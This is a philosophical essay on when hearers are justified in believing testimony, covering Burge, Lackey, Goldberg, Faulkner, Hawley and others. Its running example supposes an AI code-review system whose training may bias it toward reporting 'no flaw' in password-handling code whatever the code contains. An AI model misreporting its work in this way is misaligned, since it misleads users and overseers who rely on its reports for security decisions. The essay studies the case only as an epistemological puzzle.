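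The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. Some anti-reductionists think the finder may believe what she reads, and that being too sceptical of others without reason for doubt is also a vice. The philosopher Green gives a parallel case about perception. Someone suddenly finds herself in a strange place, looking at objects through what seems to be a window. For all she knows, it is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first ruling this out, Green sees no reason why the finder should have to check up on the aliens.

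Green's comparison is less helpful than it looks, because it isn't clear that the person at the window should believe what she sees. If she knows the place is wholly unfamiliar, caution seems sensible there too. Critics can also point out that testimony differs from perception because speakers can choose to deceive. Paul Faulkner's argument against a default right starts from this difference.

The notebook is a harder problem for Burge than for Reid or Coady. Reid bases his presumption on human nature, and Coady bases his on what a public language requires of the people who share it. The aliens aren't human and, as far as the finder knows, don't speak English. But Burge's argument covers any rational source, so if the notebook really contains an intelligible message, he seems committed to saying that the finder may believe it.

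People who can't tell a particular stranger's motive still know a good deal about what motives strangers have and how often they act on them. The finder has no such knowledge of aliens, so she can't judge whether a story about tigers would serve their purposes. The programmer knows less about the AI system's incentives than a traveller knows about a passer-by's, but more than the finder knows about the aliens'. She can name several things that might skew the system's reports in one direction or another, but she can't say how likely each is or how strong its effect would be.

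### Whether an unknown motive is a defeater

Under the presumptive-right thesis, a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker unless the hearer has a defeater. Anti-reductionists therefore need to decide whether not knowing a speaker's motives can be a defeater, and they could give at least three answers.

The simplest answer is that ignorance of a speaker's incentives can't defeat the presumptive right, because ignorance is not evidence. Burge's treatment of lying commits him to something close to this, since he lets the hearer presume that no special interest is at work until she has a reason to suspect one. This answer keeps the right useful to the hearers it is meant for, who know little about the speaker, but it also protects speakers who hide their motives well. An anti-reductionist can accept this consequence by saying that a hidden motive, like hidden red lamps that make everything in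 a factory look red, prevents knowledge but not justification.

This answer works best where motives to deceive are rare. Suppose a diner knows that a third of the enthusiastic reviews on a restaurant site are paid advertisements. She has a reason to distrust the enthusiastic review she is reading, even though she knows nothing specific about it. The factory visitor would be in the same position if he learned that red lamps were shining on a third of the production lines but didn't know which. So an unknown motive can be a defeater when sources of that kind are often interested. This is consistent with the principle that only evidence can be a defeater, because the diner's evidence is the frequency of paid reviews. It also explains why readers are right to be wary of the blogger.

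Deciding which kind a source belongs to is harder. Joan is both an expert on Japanese prints and a person with a print to sell, and these two kinds of speaker may mislead at very different rates. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest kind about which the hearer has real information, which for Joan's customer is people with a print to sell. The programmer could class the AI's report with what companies say about their own products, which is often biased, or with the results of software tools such as compilers, which mostly aren't. Neither comparison fits well, and she has no figures for the kind that does, AI reviews of live code. An anti-reductionist who takes this approach could reach either verdict about her, depending on the comparison he chose.

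An unknown motive might also count against a belief because the hearer ought to have looked into it. An investor might put her savings into a fund on a website's recommendation without scrolling down to the line disclosing that the site earns a commission. She has no reason to distrust the site, but only because she didn't look. Lackey calls a doubt that a hearer ought to have, given the evidence available to her, a normative defeater. This extends the idea of a defeater beyond reasons the hearer already has, since the investor's fault is that she lacks one. How much a hearer should look into depends on what is at stake, how easy it is to check, and whether anything has raised the question. All three seem to call for some inquiry from a programmer who is about to release a change to password handling.

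Philosophers who accept defeaters of this kind still have to decide whether it matters what the inquiry would have found. Suppose the site earned no commission, so the investor would have found nothing. She was justified, though by luck, if only the missed evidence can defeat her belief, but not if neglecting to look is enough. The second view seems more plausible for justification, since a line that neither of two equally careless investors read shouldn't make one's belief better formed than the other's. On either view, the programmer can do her duty by making a reasonable search, reading the terms of service and whatever the developer publishes about training the system. She will probably learn something about the developer's business but little about whether the training favoured reassuring reports, so she still won't know whether the system has an incentive. A duty to inquire therefore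 rules out belief by a careless programmer but doesn't settle whether a careful one should believe the system.

### Staying alert for defeaters

The presumptive right would reward carelessness if a hearer could stay justified while paying no attention. Fricker argued that anyone who grants hearers this right must deny that they have a duty to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Goldberg and David Henderson replied in 2006 that anti-reductionists can keep the duty. They require a hearer to be counterfactually sensitive to defeaters, meaning that if there had been signs that the speaker was untrustworthy, she would have noticed them and not believed him. A tourist who asks a man for directions meets this requirement if she would have become suspicious had his friends started laughing behind him. If nobody laughs, she doesn't have to form any opinion about his honesty.

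Fricker replied to Goldberg and Henderson, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute may be mostly about whether a view with such a strong duty to monitor speakers still counts as anti-reductionism. I think the two sides do differ when a hearer watches a speaker carefully and finds no evidence for or against trusting him. Goldberg and Henderson would let her believe him, while a reductionist would ask whether finding nothing is itself a reason to trust him. The answer depends on whether she would have noticed something if he had been lying.

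Experiments on lie detection suggest that she often wouldn't. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and reports in which people without special aids or training judged whether others were lying. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly judged 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies.

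Such monitoring would help little in ordinary life. If 5 statements in every 100 are lies, a hearer who believes everything will be right 95 times. A hearer who judges as the people in the experiments did will reject about 37 true statements to avoid about 2 lies, and about 96 per cent of what she believes will be true. If half of the statements are lies, her monitoring raises the share of truths among her beliefs only from 50 to about 54 per cent. In both cases, how often her beliefs are true depends almost entirely on how honest the speakers are.

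In 2010 Kourken Michaelian used such findings to argue, against Fricker, that monitoring a speaker for trustworthiness works about as well as trusting the speaker blindly. Joseph Shieber argued in 2012 that they make it untenable to require hearers to monitor a speaker's credibility at all. Both were arguing mainly against reductionists, but the same evidence is also a problem for Goldberg and Henderson. If hearers must be able to notice most lies, very few of them meet the requirement, and anti-reductionism makes testimonial justification as scarce as its defenders say reductionism does. If hearers need only respond to the signs they can recognise, they can easily meet the requirement and still miss about half of the lies they hear.

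Sperber and colleagues take a more favourable view of human vigilance, though they accept that people are poor at reading non-verbal signs. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide only because everyone is also keeping an eye out, most of them without thinking. Hearers similarly monitor both the speaker and what the speaker says, for instance by noticing when a claim doesn't fit with what they already believe. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, defended this position at length in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are harder to fool than is commonly thought, that propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they go against what their audience already believes, and that hearers do best by asking whether a speaker's incentives match their own.

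This supports Fricker's reply to the laboratory results, that hearers in daily life have background knowledge to draw on. A mother who knows there were six biscuits in the tin doesn't need to study her son's face. But vigilance then depends on relevant knowledge, either of the subject or of the speaker's interests. The programmer has neither, since a report of no flaws fits her beliefs about her code whether or not it is true, and she doesn't know what incentives lie behind it. Readers may be able to notice a slant in other kinds of AI output, but a single false sentence about her code would look the same to her as a true one. She can be fully alert and still fail the stricter reading of Goldberg and Henderson's requirement, because she would not have noticed if the report had been biased.

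## Reliabilist and mixed accounts

Reductionists and anti-reductionists both judge a hearer by her own reasons, including her reasons for doubt. Reliabilists ask whether her belief came about in a way that usually leads to the truth. Alvin Goldman proposed the general view, process reliabilism, in 1979. On this view, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing what she sees in daylight because eyesight like hers mostly gives true beliefs, even if she has no opinion about how well her eyes work.

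Testimonial reliabilism applies this idea to being told things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hearer's justification consists in the reliability of the processes that produced her belief. She doesn't need to know, or have evidence, that they are reliable, although reliabilists usually agree that a defeater would remove her justification. So the programmer may be justified in believing what the AI system tells her without knowing its incentives, provided her belief was reliably produced.

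### Whose processes count

Two processes lead to a belief from testimony. The speaker makes a statement, and the hearer accepts it, with more or less attention to whether it deserves belief. Reliabilists disagree about which of these processes affects whether the hearer's belief is justified.

Judging testimony only by the reliability of the speaker's process gives odd results. Jennifer Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Kevin is an excellent source on this, but Quinn would have believed him despite massive evidence that he was lying, so it seems wrong to say that Quinn knows Kevin is moving.

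On the older reliabilist view, whether a hearer's belief is justified depends only on the process by which she forms it. Goldman wrote that justification seems to depend on "how a cognizer deals with his environmental input", that is, on how well a person handles the information that reaches her. A speaker's words are then part of the input, like the light that reaches the hearer's eyes.

Sanford Goldberg argues that the speaker's process counts as well, and he uses two versions of Wilma's story to show it. In the bad version, Fred makes up his story about Barney for reasons of his own and is right by luck. In the good version, he tells Wilma the same thing because he knows it, and she can't see any difference. Goldberg's argument runs roughly as follows:

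1. Wilma knows where Barney was in the good version but not in the bad one.
2. Everything that happens in her own mind is the same in both.
3. Justification is what turns a true belief into knowledge, except in Gettier cases, where a belief is justified but true only by luck.
4. The bad version is not a Gettier case.
5. So Wilma is justified only in the good version, and the difference must lie in Fred.

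Goldberg concludes that the process that forms Wilma's belief begins in Fred's mind. He calls this the extendedness hypothesis.

His opponents mostly accept the first two steps and reject the fourth. Gerken (2012), in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, explains that they distinguish a process that is reliable over the whole range of situations in which people use it from one that is reliable in the situation at hand. Goldman's best-known example is a driver who looks at a real barn in a district where, unknown to her, most of the barns are only painted fronts. Her belief is justified because her eyesight is reliable in general, but she doesn't know that she is looking at a barn because she can't tell barns from fronts in this district. Similarly, trusting Fred is reliable in general but wasn't on one day, which would leave Wilma justified but without knowledge.

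Goldberg answers with a case that involves no such luck. A speaker glances at what seems to be a familiar object, some way off, slightly obscured and in poor light. He sincerely and correctly says what it is, but his way of telling wasn't quite reliable enough for knowledge. Goldberg thinks that a hearer who believes him doesn't know either, and that the only explanation left is that she lacks justification. Gerken thinks this explanation is unnecessary, because if a thoroughly unreliable speaker can deprive a hearer of knowledge without affecting her justification, so can one who falls slightly short. Malmgren, reviewing *Relying on Others*, the book in which Goldberg makes the argument, has no firm intuition about whether the hearer knows. She adds that if a slight shortfall in the speaker's reliability removes the hearer's justification, a large one must too, so Goldberg would have to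 call hearers unjustified even in the clearest Gettier cases.

Goldberg also appeals to memory. If someone formed a belief carelessly years ago, a good memory doesn't improve it, and he thinks a hearer's belief likewise inherits the faults of what she hears. But the person who remembers was careless herself, whereas Wilma did nothing wrong. Malmgren also doubts that the hypothesis can be limited to testimony. Suppose a woman sees someone running fast from the beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming. Her belief is only as reliable as the runner's own impressions, yet he told her nothing, and nobody would normally say her belief began in his mind.

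Goldberg's view is still an option after these replies, but they remove most of the reason to adopt it. He has kept the general position, and in *Testimonial reliance* (2022) he argues that relying on a speaker's word has features that theories confined to the hearer cannot represent.

### Motives that the hearer cannot see

If Goldberg is right, a hearer can lose her justification because the speaker has a motive she has no hint of. Two equally careful hearers with the same evidence can differ in justification because one of them happened to ask a speaker with something to gain. Neither could discover whether she was the one with justification by thinking harder about her own reasons.

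If justification depends only on the hearer's process of forming beliefs, a rare hidden motive can deprive her of knowledge but not of justification. Frederick Schmitt describes a patient whose doctor seems to test him thoroughly for strep throat but is really guessing. Schmitt finds the patient as justified as one whose doctor did the test. Gerken's reason, which a reliabilist can accept, is that believing doctors about medical matters is reliable in the patient's society. By the same reasoning, if most doctors guessed, even patients with careful doctors would lose this justification, even if nobody suspected anything.

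Some philosophers give a speaker's surroundings a similar role in knowledge, and hold that a hearer can't gain knowledge from a reliable speaker if the people around that speaker are unreliable. Goldberg has used a case of this sort, in which a hearer looking for information in a room full of liars happens to pick the one reliable person. The review of *Anti-Individualism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the case.

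The two stories about Fred leave out a common kind of interested source. Suppose Fred knows that Barney is at the conference but also has a motive for saying so, and would have said the same if Barney had been at the pub. Fred's belief comes from a reliable process, but his statement comes from an unreliable one. Goldberg's hypothesis concerns the processes "implicated in the production of that testimony", which suggests that Wilma is unjustified here too. An AI system could be in Fred's position if it examined the code competently and found no flaw, but its training would have led it to report none anyway.

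If only the programmer's own process counts, her belief is justified only if her way of accepting AI reports mostly gives her true beliefs. Whether it does depends on how one describes it. She is accepting what an AI system says, accepting a security review from an AI system, and accepting this system's all-clear on live code, and these may differ greatly in reliability. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right description the generality problem. Goldberg sets it aside, and no reliabilist solution is widely accepted.

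If the system's process counts too, the system must also review code competently, and nothing may push its reports toward "no flaw" regardless of the code. A high share of true reports is not enough to show this. Suppose 95 of every 100 changes are sound. A system that always reports no flaw will be right 95 per cent of the time without looking at any code. A reliabilist who doesn't want to call that a reliable review must also require, for instance, that the system would probably have reported a flaw if there had been one.

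### Barnett's two informants

Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, describes a case that counts against making a hearer's justification depend on the speaker's reliability. Sherlock, who is reliable, and Clouseau, who isn't, tell a hearer things about unrelated matters. Her evidence doesn't favour either speaker, and she believes both. A reliabilist who counts the speaker's reliability has to say that her belief from Sherlock is justified and her belief from Clouseau is not.

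Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since the hearer has done equally well with both men. Barnett traces the trouble to what people do when they call a belief justified. They don't only praise the belief, he thinks, but recommend holding it. If so, the unequal verdict leads to bad advice:

1. Suppose that she ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau.
2. Anyone who considers a claim either believes it or withholds belief, so she ought to withhold belief from what Clouseau said.
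3. She therefore ought to believe Sherlock while withholding belief from Clouseau.
4. But she has no reason to prefer Sherlock, so doing this would be flagrantly irrational, and nobody ought to be flagrantly irrational.
5. So the supposition in the first step is false.

Barnett argues that it makes little difference if "justified" means only that she may hold a belief, because the verdict would still allow her only to withhold belief in Clouseau's claim.

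A reliabilist can avoid the unequal verdict by describing the process more broadly. If both beliefs come from trusting what people say, they share one process and have the same standing. Barnett concedes this, but he suspects similar cases will arise wherever a reliabilist draws the line between processes. If she separates trusting doctors from trusting quacks, for example, a patient may meet one of each and be unable to tell them apart.

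A reliabilist can also accept the verdict and deny that justification has much to do with advice. Barnett grants that the belief from Sherlock is better in some sense. The reliabilist can say that this is all she means by "justified", and that the hearer's rationality is a separate matter. But reliabilists already let defeaters remove justification, to avoid approving of a single belief that is irrational from the hearer's own point of view. They therefore need to explain why they approve of an irrational combination of beliefs.

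Suppose the programmer sends two changes to two AI systems, and both report no flaw. Training has biased only one system toward reassurance, but she knows nothing that distinguishes them. The claim that only one of her beliefs is justified would be useful to an auditor who could inspect the training, but not to her, because she must treat the two reports alike until she learns more. If she learns that one system is biased but not which, she has a reason to doubt both reports, and even a reliabilist can then say that she should believe neither.

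### Combining the requirements

Croce presents a dilemma for the traditional views. Knowledge from testimony is too hard to get if it always requires independent evidence, and too easy if it never does. Mixed accounts are meant to avoid this dilemma by placing requirements on both speaker and hearer, or by requiring evidence only from some hearers or in some situations.

Lackey argues that testimony justifies a belief only if the speaker is in fact reliable and the hearer has some positive reasons, not based on testimony, for relying on him. Because the speaker's reliability supplies part of the justification, the hearer's reasons need only be good enough to make relying on him not irrational. Small children might have reasons this modest, but the person who found the aliens' notebook has none.

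Another of Lackey's cases suggests that the speaker needs to make reliable statements rather than have reliable beliefs. Stella, a creationist teacher, has read the textbooks and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know this from her. So a speaker with contrary convictions can be a good source if they don't affect what she says. An AI system could presumably make reliable statements whether or not it has any beliefs.

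On Lackey's account, the programmer's belief is justified only if the system is in fact a reliable reviewer and she has some reason of her own to rely on it. She might once have seen it point out a password that a colleague had left in the code, which she could confirm by looking. If training has made its all-clears unreliable, this reason won't justify her belief. The verdict is less clear if the system is reliable on most subjects and biased only about security. Fred is a generally reliable speaker even in the bad version of his story, so the verdict depends on whether the condition concerns the speaker's reliability in general or on the particular occasion. Lackey's account also faces Barnett's objection, because if the hearer has equally modest reasons to rely on Sherlock and Clouseau, it again implies that the two beliefs are not equally justified.

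Wright offers a more permissive combination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A hearer's belief can get its justification from her own evidence, from the speaker's reliability, or from evidence that the speaker has and passes on to her. The programmer would then be justified if the system were reliable, even if she had no evidence that it was. Justification is easier to get on this account than on Lackey's, but the programmer still cannot tell whether she has it.

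Fricker's later view is mixed too, because it exempts small children from the demand for evidence. The programmer is an adult, so she needs evidence that the system is trustworthy about this change. Her unfamiliarity with AI systems doesn't plausibly put her in a child's position, because she has long experience of products that fall short of their makers' claims and can ask what might bias a review.

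*Looking beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* (Bräuer 2018) argues that whether a hearer needs evidence to believe a speaker depends on risk rather than age. Bob, who is meeting friends for a beer, asks a pedestrian the time and may simply believe the answer. Nadja, a surgeon, asks a colleague which procedure is most promising for a patient with a severe heart defect, and she needs evidence that he is qualified to answer. Bräuer asks how she would fare in a malpractice trial if she could say only that she had no reason not to believe him.

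He explains the difference by a norm that people should assert something only when they are in a good enough position to do so. Everyone needs true beliefs and depends on others for them, so he thinks we should expect such a norm to develop. Its standard has to be fairly high, because speakers often don't know what hearers will do with the information, but not so high that people could seldom tell each other anything. Hearers who understand the norm may presume that speakers meet it, which is usually enough. Nadja needs more assurance than the norm provides, which she could get from evidence that her colleague is an expert, or that he knows a life is at stake and would speak up only if he were certain.

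One might object that Nadja's belief is justified and that the danger affects only whether she may act on it. Bräuer replies that people defend their actions by citing their beliefs, so criticizing an action is often criticizing a belief. This reply isn't decisive, since a climber can reasonably believe that a rope will hold and still test it first. Greco (2021) defends the related claim that, if anti-reductionism is true, the standards for attributing knowledge vary with practical context.

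Bräuer also answers an objection from Fricker about motives. He had compared the norm with traffic rules, which let drivers assume that others will keep to the correct side of the road. Fricker pointed out that every driver has an interest in doing so, whereas speakers often have an interest in deceiving their hearers. Bräuer thinks it would be paranoid always to consider whether a speaker has a hidden agenda. In his view, a hearer needs further evidence only when she has a concrete reason to suspect one, as with an actor hired to praise a deodorant on television.

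Changing password handling is high-risk, so Bräuer would require the programmer to have evidence that the AI system is especially good at finding security flaws, or that it takes the risk into account. If she had that evidence and no concrete sign of bias, she could believe the report. But it is doubtful that his norm applies to AI systems, because he bases it on needs that human beings share. His answer also seems too lenient about motives. If high stakes oblige Nadja to find out whether her colleague knows his subject, they should also oblige her to find out whether he owns shares in the company that makes the equipment for one of the procedures.

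## Trust and assurance when speaker and hearer want different things

In *Knowledge on Trust* (2011), the philosopher Paul Faulkner agrees with reductionists that a hearer needs a reason to believe a speaker, because speakers and hearers want different things from a conversation. But he argues that trusting the speaker can be reason enough, even without evidence about the speaker.

### The problem of cooperation

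Faulkner calls the conflict between speakers' and hearers' interests the problem of cooperation. His argument, parts of which Graham (2012), in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms*, quotes and discusses, runs roughly as follows:

1. Hearers take part in conversations about facts because they want to learn the truth.
2. Speakers take part because they want to influence what others think, feel and do, and for this they need others to believe them.
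3. So the best outcome for a speaker is that the hearer believes him while he stays free to tell the truth or not, as it suits him.
4. People act on their own preferences.
5. So a speaker may have many reasons for saying something besides wanting to inform the hearer, and his saying it doesn't show which of them moved him.
6. A false belief leaves the hearer worse off than having no opinion.
7. Therefore, it is unreasonable for her to believe him unless she has some reason to expect him to be truthful.

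The argument doesn't imply that speakers usually lie. Telling the truth may serve a speaker's interests nearly all the time, but a hearer who knows only that the speaker has made a claim can't tell whether it does so now.

*Cooperation and trust in conversational exchanges* (Faulkner 2008) illustrates the problem through the example of a used-car salesman who assures a nervous buyer that the car has had one previous owner, an old lady. The paper explicitly assumes that each person acts on his own preferences, which may include generous ones, and that the hearer doesn't know the speaker's. Faulkner borrows game theory's distinction between risk, where one can estimate the probability of a bad outcome, and uncertainty, where one can't. A hearer who doesn't know the speaker's preferences faces uncertainty, and Faulkner concludes that she should reject what he tells her.

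This conclusion depends on a cautious rule for decisions under uncertainty, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. Someone who minded missing a truth more than accepting a falsehood could reasonably choose differently. But Faulkner thinks hearers rarely face uncertainty, since they can nearly always form some view of a speaker's motives, except perhaps in a one-off encounter. The programmer's position is close to this exception, because she can't say how likely it is that an incentive influenced the AI system's report.

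### The Trust Game and the Testimony Game

Faulkner compares the hearer's position with an experiment that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation. Hawley (2012) describes the standard version in *The Trust Game and the Testimony Game*. An experimenter gives £10 to an investor, who can keep it or transfer any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter quadruples the transfer, so if the investor sends £4, the trustee receives £16. He can then keep it all or send some back.

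If he sends back £8, the investor finishes with £14 and the trustee with £8, so both are better off than if she had transferred nothing. But a trustee who will never meet her again and cares only about money will keep the whole £16 and leave her with £6. An investor who foresees this will keep her £10. In experiments, however, many investors transfer money and some trustees send some back, even when they play only once.

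In the Testimony Game, the hearer plays the investor and the speaker plays the trustee. The hearer's stake is her lack of an opinion, which is worth more than a false belief but less than a true one.

| | Trust Game | Testimony Game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The investor has £10 | The hearer has no opinion |
| Taking the risk | She transfers money | She believes the speaker |
| If the other player cooperates | She gets back more than she sent | She gains a true belief, if the speaker is competent |
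| If he does not | She loses what she sent | She may acquire a false belief |
| His temptation | To keep all the money | To enjoy her belief and say whatever suits him |

In both games, the players do well if they cooperate, but the one who has to take the risk seems to have no good reason to take it. Faulkner looks for something that would make taking the risk reasonable.

### Predictive and affective trust

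One solution is for the hearer to work out the speaker's motives. Faulkner takes a list of general motives for cooperating from the philosopher Bernard Williams. People may fear sanctions, stand to gain in the particular case, or value cooperation or friendly relations for their own sake. A doctor can lose his licence, a scientist who fabricates results can lose his job, and a dealer who sells too many bad cars gets a bad reputation. A hearer who knows such things can often predict that a speaker will tell the truth. Faulkner uses the term "predictive trust" for depending on someone to do something and predicting that he will do it, which is also the sense in which a person can trust her car to start.

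Reductionists could accept this solution, and Faulkner agrees that it often works. But he thinks that people often trust a speaker without assessing his reliability, and that reductionists don't explain why speakers are reliable enough for such predictions to succeed. He also points out that a speaker who tells the truth only because he dreads embarrassment has a reason to avoid only the errors that others will notice. Williams describes someone who misleads by truthfully remarking, "Someone has been opening your mail", when he has been opening it himself.

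A hearer has affective trust in a speaker if she knowingly depends on him to tell her the truth and expects his knowledge of this to move him to do so. She expects this of him as people expect good manners of each other, and would resent it if he let her down. Graham (2013), reviewing *Knowledge on Trust*, illustrates predictive trust with a man who leaves his office keys at home because a colleague always arrives first. If she is late one day, he has only made a bad prediction. If he had told her that he had lost his keys and was relying on her to let him in, he could feel let down by her.

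A hearer who affectively trusts a speaker presumes that he will see her need for information as a reason to be truthful. If he does, what he tells her is probably true, so the presumption gives her a reason to believe him. Faulkner distinguishes this presumption from a belief based on evidence. People can decide to trust someone, for instance by giving a friend the benefit of the doubt, but they can't decide to believe that he is honest.

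The hearer's dependence can also give the speaker a reason to be truthful. If he agrees that the two of them should respond to each other's needs, her need for information is a reason to inform her. Even if he doesn't agree, he has an interest in avoiding the resentment she will feel if he lets her down. Philip Pettit's 1995 paper "The Cunning of Trust" describes a related mechanism. People want others to think well of them, and someone who visibly relies on another person offers him her good opinion if he proves reliable. Faulkner accepts that trust can work this way, but he thinks a trustworthy speaker responds to the hearer's need and doesn't act only to win approval or escape resentment.

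Hinchman, whose own theory of testimony appears below, objected that on this account a hearer could give herself a reason to believe a speaker merely by trusting him. In *Replies*, Faulkner (2012) accepts this consequence and finds it harmless in a society where people generally honour trust. He adds that whether the hearer gains knowledge or warranted belief depends on whether the speaker really is trustworthy. Wilma could therefore reasonably have believed Fred on trust, but her belief would not have been warranted, because he had made up his story. On this view, the programmer could give herself a reason to believe the system by deciding to trust it, but whether she gained knowledge or warranted belief would depend on whether the system was trustworthy.

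Faulkner also limits when trust is reasonable. He says a hearer shouldn't ignore compelling evidence that someone would treat her dependence as an opportunity, and his example is again buying a used car. So affective trust helps little when the speaker's interest is obvious. It helps more when the interest is unknown, provided the hearer can sensibly presume that her need matters to the speaker.

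### Hawley's four differences

Hawley doubts that the two games are similar enough to support Faulkner's argument. She gives four differences:

- **Order of moves.** The investor acts before the trustee does anything, but a speaker has already made a statement when the hearer decides whether to believe him. His volunteering it is some evidence about him. He also has to choose whether to be truthful before he knows whether she will believe him, so he can't respond to her trust as a trustee can respond to a generous transfer.
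- **The cost of never taking a risk.** An investor who never transfers money takes home £10 every time, which is not bad. A hearer who never believes anyone will end up with very few beliefs, because she can check so little for herself.
- **What the other player can withhold.** The trustee withholds cash, which has a value in a single game. The speaker withholds trustworthiness rather than truth, since the truth may happen to suit him, as when he boasts of a real achievement. Trustworthiness means telling the truth when it is inconvenient too, so it makes full sense only over a series of exchanges.
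- **Fixed roles.** Investors and trustees keep their parts even when they play repeatedly, whereas people in a conversation take turns as speaker and hearer.

Hawley suggests that the first two differences, and perhaps the last, could support a default right to believe speakers. She also doubts that the Trust Game is about trust. The trustee never agreed to return any money, so keeping it may be mean, but it doesn't make him untrustworthy. A speaker who makes a statement, however, is in effect asking the hearer to believe him.

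Faulkner replies that the analogy requires only that the games have the same pay-off structure, and that Hawley doesn't dispute the interests that give them this structure. He thinks the order of moves would matter little if the hearer began by asking her question aloud, and that a speaker's statement is compatible with many motives anyway. This seems right about interested sources, who readily volunteer statements. The programmer did ask her question aloud, but the system answers almost every request, so she learns nothing about its incentives from the fact that it answered hers.

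Faulkner replies that, even if never taking a risk has drawbacks, remaining ignorant is still better than believing a falsehood, just as keeping £10 is better than losing it. This doesn't fully answer Hawley's point, which is about a policy rather than a single decision. A person who never believed anyone could hardly find her way to work. But that doesn't show that she may believe any particular speaker without a reason, since she could believe people when she has some reason to and suspend judgement otherwise. The programmer can likewise suspend judgement about one report without giving up testimony, although she may then have to delay a release or pay a specialist.

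### Whose attitude makes testimony reliable

To explain why a speaker would care about a hearer's need, Faulkner says that people follow a social norm of telling the truth informatively. Graham uses "social norm" to mean a way of behaving that most members of a group follow, partly because members approve of it and disapprove of departures. People may conform to win approval, but they often internalise a norm, meaning they come to follow it because it seems right, even when nobody would know if they broke it.

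The ultimatum game provides evidence that internalised norms can outweigh narrow self-interest. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $100, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the proposer would offer $1 and the other would accept. But across many cultures, proposers tend to offer around $40, and the other player tends to refuse much smaller offers. Graham reports the now standard explanation, that people have internalised norms of fair division. Faulkner thinks speakers have similarly internalised a norm of truthfulness.

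Graham agrees about the norm but argues that it makes speakers trustworthy whatever the hearer's attitude, so the hearer's trust is unnecessary. Faulkner demanded a reason for belief because speakers seemed to care only about influencing hearers. Graham replies that if most speakers have internalised the norm, they also care about informing people, and the general ground for suspicion disappears. Such speakers don't need the hearer's trust to motivate them, and will tell the truth even to someone who, because of brain damage, doesn't care whether others are honest. Parents tell small children the truth because they care about them, and the children learn from it without any view about what their parents owe them.

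Faulkner answers that a trustworthy speaker responds to the hearer's need, and that he never meant her expectations to be the speaker's motive. He clears up a misunderstanding but also concedes a good deal, because if her need alone moves the speaker, he would have told her the truth whether or not she trusted him, and her trust does not make his statement more reliable.

His other main reply, which is stronger, is that the demand for a reason applies wherever people communicate, but a social norm operates only among the people who have internalised it. He argues that an entitlement resting on the norm would really be a reductionist's inference from the premise that speakers of a certain type tend to be reliable. He also denies that there is a clear stage at which children gain knowledge from testimony but are too unsophisticated to have any reason for accepting it.

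In his review, Graham argues that an entitlement can rest on a local fact. He points out that nearly all human faculties are only contingently reliable, and if this disqualified them, hardly any belief would be justified. On his view, an entitlement requires a connection with the truth that isn't accidental, and a norm that speakers have internalised supplies one.

Faulkner and Graham therefore agree that testimony is reliable because of something in speakers, but disagree about what the hearer must add. Their dispute would make little difference to the programmer until she knew whether anything in an AI system makes its testimony reliable. People learn the norm from parents and others, and guilt and shame help to enforce it, so, like Reid's natural tendency to speak the truth, it gives a reason to trust only human speakers. Without some other explanation of why an AI system's reports should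 be true, Graham's account gives her no more reason to believe them than Faulkner's does.

### The speaker's guarantee

Defenders of the assurance view also look to the relationship between speaker and hearer, but they think the act of telling gives the hearer a reason to believe. In Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), a speaker who tells someone that p openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this makes his words a reason to believe it. The speaker offers something like a guarantee, which Moran thinks is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

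*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. He slights her if he doesn't treat her word as any reason to believe it, unless he doubts her watch because he saw her bang it against a lamp-post. If he only overhears her telling someone else, disregarding her word doesn't necessarily slight her. Hinchman concludes that telling is more than asserting something in another person's presence. The speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising this intention. He gains this reason only if he accepts the invitation, and other information can still defeat it.

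A hearer who accepts the invitation is entitled to ask the speaker for a reason if someone challenges the belief, and if she can't give one, she has misled him. In Hinchman's example, Stephen avoids this burden. He thinks his companion Anna was cruel to her mother, but telling her so would start a row, so he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. This gives Anna evidence of what he thinks, but not the right to demand that he justify it.

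The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that a speaker's assurance isn't evidence. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it, but nobody can give an assurance unintentionally. This difference in how assurances and fingerprints come about doesn't explain how an assurance makes a belief more likely to be true, or better in any other way that matters to someone who wants the truth.

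Jennifer Lackey's eavesdropper example illustrates the difficulty. A speaker tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of them noticing. Evelyn and the friend know the same things about the speaker, are equally good at judging testimony, and have no reason to doubt him. He has given an assurance only to the friend, yet it is hard to see how this makes the friend's belief better justified than Evelyn's. The friend has a right to complain if the shop turns out to be shut, but that right isn't a reason to think the shop is open.

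When a speaker has a motive to mislead, an eavesdropper may even be better off than the person addressed. Suppose a dealer guarantees to a buyer that a car's gearbox is sound, and she then overhears him telling his brother on the phone that it won't last the winter. He invited her to trust only the first statement, but she should believe the second, because he had no interest in her hearing it. Hinchman himself notes that an overheard remark can be more convincing than one addressed to the hearer, and that people more easily suspect a speaker of lying to them than of lying to a stranger.

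A guarantee can still matter if it exposes the speaker to a loss. A dealer who promises in writing to pay for repairs has less to gain from praising a bad gearbox. But anyone who reads the promise can take it as a sign that he believes the gearbox is sound. It is therefore ordinary evidence about his motives, and Evelyn could use it just as well as the buyer could.

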